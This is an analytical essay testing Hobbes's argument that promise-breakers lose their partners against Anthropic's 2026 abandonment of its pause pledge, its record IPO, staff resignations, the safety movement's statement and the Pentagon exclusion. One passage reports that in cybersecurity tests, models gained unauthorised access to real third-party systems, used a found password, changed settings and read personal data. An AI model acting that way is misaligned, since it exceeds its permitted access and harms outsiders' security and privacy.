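In October 2026, METR, the non-profit that collects developers' frameworks, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

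In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be a good reason, but the public must still rely on the word of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

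On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Under version 3.0 of the policy, a model meets this threshold if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy used the same measure for its highest research threshold. According to Karnofsky, crossing that threshold would have required the company to pause or slow down. Anthropic could have argued that it did not yet have to stop, because the old threshold concerned what a model could already do, but it has not needed that argument since February.

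## How investors, customers and business partners responded

Anthropic first sold shares to the public nine days after announcing that it had met this threshold. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The pause commitment had ended almost nine months earlier, so the investors, suppliers and customers Anthropic depended on had already had time to react. Under the old policy, buyers of the shares would have had to consider whether the company was about to pause.

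### Investors before and after the change

In February 2026, shortly before it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, notes that this valuation put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and that roughly $15 billion of the money came from earlier commitments by large cloud computing companies. Amazon had announced its $5 billion share of that in April, so at least this part came after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

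The May valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the company at $900 billion without it. A stake bought in February was then worth about 2.4 times what the investor had paid, if Anthropic issued few other shares in between.

The February investors come closest of all Anthropic's business partners to the people in Hobbes's reply, because they handed over their money while the pledge was still in force. Any who invested because of the pledge were like the farmer who has already spent a day working in his neighbour's field. But their shares more than doubled in value in three months, so they were unlikely to complain.

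Most investors, customers and business partners may never have relied on Anthropic's pause commitment. The company's May announcement quotes four investors, who praise the demand for its Claude models, the progress of the technology and, in one case, the company's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum". None of them mentions the commitment. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose whom to quote, and investors who had turned the company down would not be included.

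An investor who doubts a company's word can still invest, but ask for a lower price or more control. Anthropic's investors paid a higher price and got little control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that must approve some of Anthropic's risk reports.

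The public offering had a similar result. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Combs's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), so the offering covered about 5% of the company. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. If Anthropic had been able to sell them all at that price, it would have raised nearly $14 billion more. ABC News mentions growing public unease about the risks of AI, but this evidently did not deter enough buyers to matter.

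### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to a chart that accompanies Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list risks partly to keep shareholders from later suing them over omissions, so the section's length is a poor guide to how worried anyone is. But several of the warnings concern safety and what it might cost.

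In 2026, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and warned that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. In 2023, the company had promised to pause in very nearly this situation.

Anthropic also warns that its views on safety could hurt the business, citing the danger of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It tells investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). So the company thought it might lose customers for keeping its limits on military use, the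 reverse of what Hobbes predicts.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also finds that it will not slow down alone. It is prepared to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other measures its chief executive has proposed for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry. It tells investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

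Anthropic apparently judged that investors would rather hear that safety was affordable. If it had thought they would pay extra for a company that keeps expensive safety promises, it would have had every reason to emphasise the significant sacrifices it had made. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests that this judgement was sensible. An analyst there calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and wants the company to disclose any serious incidents, but also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

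The buyers did learn about some harm to outsiders. Mills reports that, according to the prospectus, four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Investors still bought the shares. The British stock market had likewise reacted little to misconduct against third parties.

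Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them. That is a fair description of the filing, but a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares. The people the pause commitment was meant to protect are not party to the sale, and nobody has to tell them anything before it goes ahead.

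Investors have one selfish reason to care about catastrophes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a really bad AI incident. Anthropic's shareholders could then lose their entire investment. A shareholder who takes this risk seriously can avoid the loss by selling his shares, but the sale takes no money away from Anthropic.

### Suppliers

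Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can provide. Its May announcement listed new agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic had also arranged to use chips in two of SpaceX's data centres. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested in the same round.

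These suppliers had little reason to leave. They make money when Anthropic trains and runs larger models, so a long pause would have cost them sales, and those who had also invested in Anthropic would have lost money on their investment too. The suppliers also have contracts to ensure that Anthropic pays them, and Mills notes that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand.

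These agreements have also made a pause much harder. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, earning $750 billion would take about eleven years. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the public offering, and even with the proceeds it could cover only a little over a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or more investors. If Anthropic misses certain payments, it may default on other agreements too and lose access to the computers.

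Anthropic has bound itself tightly to its suppliers, as Lovett would advise, but it never made a similarly binding commitment to the public. If it now wanted to restore the pause commitment, it would first have to explain how it would pay for data centres it was not using.

Anthropic still depends on other people despite its savings, which would run out long before it had met its obligations. The defaulting country in Bulow and Rogoff's model, by contrast, can live on its foreign assets.

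### OpenAI, xAI and Google

Other developers that weakened or broke their pledges have also kept their partners, although their cases are harder to interpret.

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI some months before the superalignment pledge, so it cannot have relied on the pledge. It remained a major shareholder after the superalignment team broke up. Its cloud service now sells Claude as well as OpenAI's models, but a cloud company has good commercial reasons to offer both. By mid-2026 OpenAI was preparing to go public too. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, reports that OpenAI had filed a confidential draft prospectus.

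xAI is a tempting example because the Future of Life Institute's experts gave it a failing grade. It now belongs to SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in its own public offering in June 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion, according to ABC News. But SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service. Its buyers could have thought very little of xAI, or never thought about it, and still wanted the shares. The offering shows at most that owning a developer with a failing grade did not stop SpaceX from raising a great deal of money.

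Anthropic, which has the best grade for its safety framework, rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns a developer with one of the worst grades. Anthropic presumably chose SpaceX for its chips.

By June 2026, even Google, with its advertising profits, had announced plans to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The same article predicts that most institutional investors will in effect own a share of all the big AI companies. These investors would have little reason to move their money from one developer to another over a broken promise. They might well prefer that all the developers keep their promises, since a catastrophe could ruin their whole portfolios, but selling one company's shares would do almost nothing to hold the developers to those promises.

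### What made customers hesitate

Anthropic did not lose enough customers in the spring of 2026 to slow its growth. Its annualized revenue rose from nearly $20 billion early in the year to more than $47 billion in May.

Revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which would be high for most companies but was disappointing for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, some were unhappy about how long the company keeps data from its newer Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer.

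This suggests that customers had a choice. If they can hold back over a disappointing model or a rule about stored data, they could also have held back over the pause commitment in the spring. The comparison is imperfect because a bad model affects a customer's work every day, while the pause commitment had never affected it.

Business buyers also care about price. In June, Axios reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so this threatened it more than it would a company that sells more to consumers.

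Anthropic seems to have thought that customers wanted fewer safeguards, or at least less noticeable ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said in early September that a new release would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often in cybersecurity questions. These cuts did not necessarily make the models more dangerous, because more accurate filters also interrupt fewer harmless requests. Karnofsky had described customers complaining about such interruptions.

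OpenAI was meanwhile limiting the release of Astra and talking more soberly about the risks. Yet, on Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. OpenAI probably did better because it had the better model, and one quarter is limited evidence, but its caution evidently did not drive customers away.

That September, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. Hornstein reported in The Information, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that this had alarmed some of the start-ups that buy their models. These customers seem to have worried that the developers might keep their safety pledges. A start-up often builds its product on the assumption that next year's model will do what this year's cannot, so it has a lot to lose if the improvements stop. The report does not show that customers in general felt the same way.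 Hornstein also thought it unclear how the pledges would affect the two companies' share offerings, but Anthropic's offering still set a record.

Consumers can leave more easily than businesses, and some have left over military work. After OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, some users campaigned for others to give up ChatGPT, and some switched to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, its best-known safety promise, only days before. Users who switched on principle either hadn't heard about this or cared more about surveillance and weapons.

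A boycott of this kind has to be very large or last a long time to hurt a developer. If a million people each stop paying $20 a month, the developer loses $240 million over a year, which is less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised in its May round. People who delete a free app, or who cancel for a month and come back, cost the company much less. The embarrassment may matter more, especially to employees, but the income a frontier developer loses to a consumer boycott is a much milder penalty than the exile Hobbes describes.

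### Whether the broken pledge made any difference

It is tempting to conclude that dropping the pause commitment cost Anthropic nothing, or even that it helped. The figures do not establish either.

To measure the effect of breaking the pledge, we would need to know how Anthropic would have done if it had kept its word. We have no similar company to compare it with, since its main rivals had weakened their pause commitments too. If partners were punishing the whole industry a little for this, comparing AI companies with each other would not reveal it.

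Demand was also growing so fast that it could have hidden a substantial loss of revenue. Suppose the change had driven away a tenth of the revenue Anthropic would otherwise have had in May. Without the change, the company would have been on track for about $52 billion a year instead of $47 billion. The missing $5 billion would have been hard to notice because revenue had still more than doubled in a few months.

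PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation made sense only if the company's revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030 and it kept 40–50% of this after the direct costs of providing its service. If it kept less than 35%, a fair valuation would be 70–81% lower. An investor who values the company this way will pay close attention to small changes in computing costs, but may reasonably ignore a change in safety policy unless it affects revenue or these direct costs.

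A pause would affect investors a great deal. Anthropic's revenue had to grow at least sevenfold in about four years to justify the May price, and it is hard to see how it could if the company couldn't train better models for two of those years. Anyone who paid that price must have been fairly confident that Anthropic wouldn't pause for long. February's investors probably didn't expect a long pause either, even though the company was still officially committed to pausing when they invested. If nobody had believed that the commitment would ever make Anthropic pause, removing it would have changed little, and Anthropic's partners would have had nothing to react to.

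This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's employees had told outsiders about being bound to the mast. Perhaps would-be employees and safety researchers took the pledge most seriously, while the people with money discounted it from the start.

Some partners may also have found Anthropic's reasons persuasive. A partner who stays because he thinks the old policy was unworkable has judged the company's disposition, as Boonin-Vail thinks Hobbes's confederates do, and decided that it is still sound. A partner who never cared about the pledge can stay without making that judgement. Both would have bought shares in May, so we cannot infer from the size of that round how many there were of each.

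Studies of share prices around an announcement, like the one of missed climate targets, avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody could do one properly for Anthropic in February, because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange until November. Mowshowitz reports that the company's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% in response to its third-quarter results. Google's and Meta's shares were publicly traded throughout, but both companies are so large and sell so many other things that a change to a safety framework might not noticeably affect their share prices.

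Anthropic's shares now have a daily price and it has been revising its policy often, so it should soon be possible to study how investors react. If the price fell after the next weakened promise, that would be much better evidence for Hobbes than anything in the record so far. A rise would suggest that investors see safety promises as an expense, as they seem to see credible climate targets.

### Whether dropping the pledge was rational

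These facts bear mainly on Hobbes's premise about exclusion. Anthropic announced the change, so everyone could learn of it. Anthropic also clearly depended on other people, since it raised about $176 billion from them in 2026. Yet as far as anyone can see, its most important partners did not exclude it. Because so few left, the facts provide almost no evidence about the premise of loss, and losing Amazon or Google as a supplier might still have been disastrous.

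The investors are also a good example of a partner Hobbes leaves out, one who knows about the breach and stays because it suits him. Hobbes attributes the decision to stay to ignorance, but it is hard to call the February investors ignorant. They more than doubled their money on paper, although they may yet turn out to have been wrong.

Hobbes would also judge the decision by what Anthropic could have expected in February, not just by how things turned out. Anthropic had some grounds for confidence, since Google and OpenAI had both weakened pledges in 2025 without obviously losing investors, and the studies of fines and climate targets gave similar evidence. Keeping its partners therefore did not depend on luck that Anthropic could not have foreseen.

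The partners' behaviour shows only what Anthropic lost by dropping the commitment. What it gained depends on what it would have done otherwise. If it would have paused, dropping the commitment may have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But it could have kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause when the time came, and its investors would probably have stayed then too. In that case it gained much less, perhaps only some flexibility and a less embarrassing announcement.

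Nine months is also a short time. Someone who cancels his fire insurance and has no fire for nine months has saved the premiums, but this does not show that he was right to cancel. Partners who did not mind losing a safeguard may change their minds if a model causes a disaster that the safeguard would have prevented, particularly if the disaster is uninsurable and they own the company. If they then left, it would be for the reason Hobbes gives, which is that keeping the promise-breaker had become dangerous to them.

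Karnofsky defends Anthropic's policy change as better for safety, and the company does not claim to have made it to please investors. By the standard of safety, the $81.3 billion is only a means. Whether dropping the pledge was a good decision depends on how Anthropic uses the money and its position among its rivals, and its share price does not measure that.

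## Employees, safety organisations and governments that withdrew

Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers mostly stayed with it after it dropped its pause commitment. Some researchers and safety campaigners have left frontier developers or turned against them, but few gave a broken pledge as their main reason. The US government, the most powerful partner to abandon a developer, cut Anthropic off for refusing to lift a restriction.

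### Researchers who resigned

The departures from OpenAI's superalignment team come closest to Hobbes's picture of people leaving someone who has let them down. By insiders' accounts, the team never got the computing power it had been promised, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's resignation in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising OpenAI's priorities in general, but his criticism bears on the promise of computing power because that promise was about how much priority safety work would get.

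Others left because they feared what OpenAI was building. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but was not ready for it. He suspected that several colleagues had resigned for the same reason. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks.

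OpenAI has kept losing the people in charge of safety. According to The Next Web, its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and the company disbanded the superalignment team's successor in February 2026, after 16 months. By August the head of safety systems and the head of ethics had also left, as Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is hard to infer motives from departures alone, since people also leave for better jobs or because a reorganisation has abolished theirs. According to Tech Brew (2026), turnover is normal at big technology firms, but so many prominent exits in a short time suggest an ethical problem.

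*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), in Tech Brew, reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week in February 2026. The best known was Mrinank Sharma, whom *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) describes as Anthropic's head of AI safety. Sharma left before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24. He may have known the change was coming, but in his farewell note, quoted in the Northeast Herald, he wrote of danger from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI. His resignation is therefore hard to read as a protest against a change in one company's policy.

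In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, citing "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of acting irresponsibly and concentrating on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also asked other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer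 reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His stated reason for leaving is easier to believe because he gave up those shares to act on it.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM says sets out when to slow development. The policy still does, but since February it has required Anthropic to slow down only under conditions that depend largely on its competitors. Someone who remembered the old version could easily have mistaken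 the answer for a firmer promise.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Outsiders had learned from OpenAI's own safety report that the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex might fall short of the company's framework. If a company loses the people who insist on candid reports, its later breaches may be harder to find.

### Whether the resignations hurt

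*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so fifty resignations would be less than 1% of its staff. The total suggests that Anthropic can still hire, but it does not show how many safety researchers have left or whether their replacements are as good. The summer's departures from OpenAI did not obviously weaken its products, since its Astra model was winning customers from Anthropic soon afterwards.

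The damage may not show up in revenue. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A developer that replaces cautious researchers with equally clever people who worry less loses nothing its investors would notice and might even move faster, but the public would be worse off.

Shares that employees receive only after a certain time also discourage them from leaving. An engineer who becomes uneasy a few months before a large payment has a strong reason to wait, and meanwhile to hope that the company's value rises. Hobbes expected the promise-breaker's dependence on others to keep him honest. Here, the employees also depend on the company that broke its promise, which makes them less likely to exclude it by leaving.

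Even so, a few departures can eventually do a company great harm. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. The full harm to OpenAI took five years to appear, and after the first year it would have seemed to have lost only seven employees. This is the best evidence from these companies' history that losing people's trust can badly harm a developer, although the founders were not reacting to a breach of any published pledge.

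On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A mass departure would be much harder to ignore than a series of individual ones. It would deprive the developers of skilled people, whose presence also reassures the public.

The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice are the ones the public would most like to have inside AI companies. Karnofsky thought Anthropic had kept its expensive promise in 2025 because staff resisted anyone who got in the way. If those staff left, the company could more easily drop its next promise. Hobbes's confederates do not face this choice, because a covenant-breaker is no longer a danger to them once they have thrown him out, whereas a researcher who leaves an AI company is in as much danger from its models as before.

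### The split with the safety movement

For most of its history Anthropic counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies, and it drew most of its early employees from them. Several prominent allies broke with it before its share offering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On November 19, the day its shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

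The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without much human help. They would have protested even if Anthropic had kept all its pledges. Its old policy allowed it to build extremely powerful systems once it had the required safeguards, but the protesters did not want anyone to build them through recursive self-improvement.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, as So8res) that he is unsure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he is sure that anyone who does so has to try everything to change the situation that makes it seem necessary, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have not done this. Like the protesters, he would not be satisfied if Anthropic only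 restored its pause commitment.

Habryka and Mowshowitz, by contrast, object to how Anthropic treated its promise, even though they think the promise was a bad one. A developer could satisfy them by admitting what its employees had led people to believe, and by making fewer commitments but keeping them. Only complaints like theirs bear directly on Hobbes's reply, because someone who opposes the whole enterprise would have refused to be Anthropic's confederate even if it had kept its promises.

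The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on November 18. The statement combines the two complaints. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

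Some of these charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did tell investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. But it did not make the February change "quietly", since it announced the change and Karnofsky defended it at length. The word might fit some smaller changes. The claim about attracting investors also looks weak, because Anthropic played down in its prospectus what it had given up for safety. The claim about employees is stronger, because staff and recruits had heard that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it.

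Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic supported California's law, but a leaked federal bill it had drafted would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

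The signatories include the leaders of several groups that want AI development to pause, and also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Steven Pinker signed, as did three Fields Medal winners and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in a press statement quoted by Constantin that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that identifies its own dominance with the greater good. Verdon can hardly object to building the technology, and most of the others had received no promise from Anthropic. They seem to share a fear of concentrated power, which a developer could provoke without breaking a promise.

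Few of the signatories had much cooperation to withdraw. Some stood to gain if Anthropic did badly, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared, and rose that day. By November 28 the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion. The statement probably did not cause the fall, because buyers could read it before trading began.

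In reply to critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remains true to this vision. The safety movement helped a great deal with this when Anthropic was small and needed recruits who would believe in it. Now that Anthropic is worth over a trillion dollars, it can recruit with money. Hobbes treats a man's need for his confederates as permanent, but Anthropic needed these allies far more in 2021 than when they left.

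### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024 and by 2025 was using versions made for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

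That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

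On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. That same day, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its best-known promise to the public. Two days later it refused to give up a less famous restriction, and only that refusal got it into trouble.

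Amodei declined on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3. The department later gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

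The government argued that an army cannot rely on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned for permission, which would be of little use in a battle. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by Fox News. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty the military should not have to bear.

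### Two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court that the government had issued two designations under different laws. Two courts therefore heard the dispute, and they disagreed.

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, but it still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the ban they had talked of treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and on March 4, the day after the formal determination, a senior official emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close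 here". The court added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had good grounds for concern. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and the argument about the military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not on its political views.

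The courts may disagree partly because they were considering different laws. The law before the California court concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person". But the judges also read the facts differently. The California court noted that a health agency whose requests Claude had refused was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. It also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation.

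On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

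### Exclusion without a breach

Anthropic's experience seems, at first sight, to count against Hobbes. Its investors stayed after it dropped a pledge, but it later lost its most powerful customer after holding to a restriction.

A defender of Hobbes can reply that refusing new terms is not the same as keeping a covenant. A farmer who turns down a bargain has neither kept his word nor broken it, and his neighbour may look for help elsewhere. This reply is right about the new contract the Pentagon wanted. It covers the old terms less fully, but those do not make Anthropic a keeper of covenants either. The contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to the two limits, so the promise was made to Anthropic. Anthropic refused to release the other side from that promise, and Hobbes allows anyone to refuse such a release.

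The case does not refute Hobbes's claim that covenant-breakers lose their confederates, since he never said that people who keep their covenants will keep all their confederates. But his advice to keep covenants depends on comparing what a person can expect from keeping them and from breaking them, and the Pentagon raised the expected loss from keeping them. In the earlier algebra, a person does better by breaking a covenant when the gain G exceeds p × q × L, the expected loss from exclusion. If keeping the covenant also carries an expected loss K, the person does better by breaking it when G + K exceeds p × q × L. Suppose breaking it would bring a gain of 1, and keeping it brings a one-in-four chance of losing a partner worth 8. K is then 2, so the expected loss from exclusion must be above 3, instead of above 1, for keeping the covenant to be the better choice.

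Hobbes's fifth law of nature, which requires people to accommodate themselves to one another, gives the Pentagon an argument. Hobbes compares a man who insists on keeping things "which to himself are superfluous, and to others necessary" to a stone that a builder throws away. Hegseth might say that this describes Anthropic. However, he had told the company that he had many other suppliers who raised no such concerns, so Claude without limits was hardly necessary to him. Anthropic also said that the limits were essential to its founding purpose.

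The Pentagon is also not a confederate in Hobbes's sense, because it belongs to the sovereign. The allies in his reply to the Foole can leave but cannot give orders, whereas the Pentagon, though a customer, could threaten to use the law to take the product. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes makes the sovereign the judge of what defence requires, so he would probably have sided with the appeals court.

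A government can also organise a boycott far better than investors can. In Vanderschraaf's model, people had to shun anyone who dealt with a guilty party. Hegseth used a single post to try to impose almost the same rule on every military contractor, but the California court held that the law did not give him that power.

Anthropic's stand also won it support from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and several technology trade associations, who filed briefs on its side in the appeals court. Some did so partly because the same thing could happen to them. CCIA, one of the associations, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might get them excluded. Partners likewise tend to punish a company for misconduct when the same thing could happen to them.

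The exclusion was expensive for Anthropic, but it was not total and did not threaten the company's survival. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The $200 million agreement, spread over two years, came to about 0.2% of the revenue Anthropic was earning by May. In April, after a judge had suspended one of the designations, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

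## Whether rival developers accept one another in new agreements

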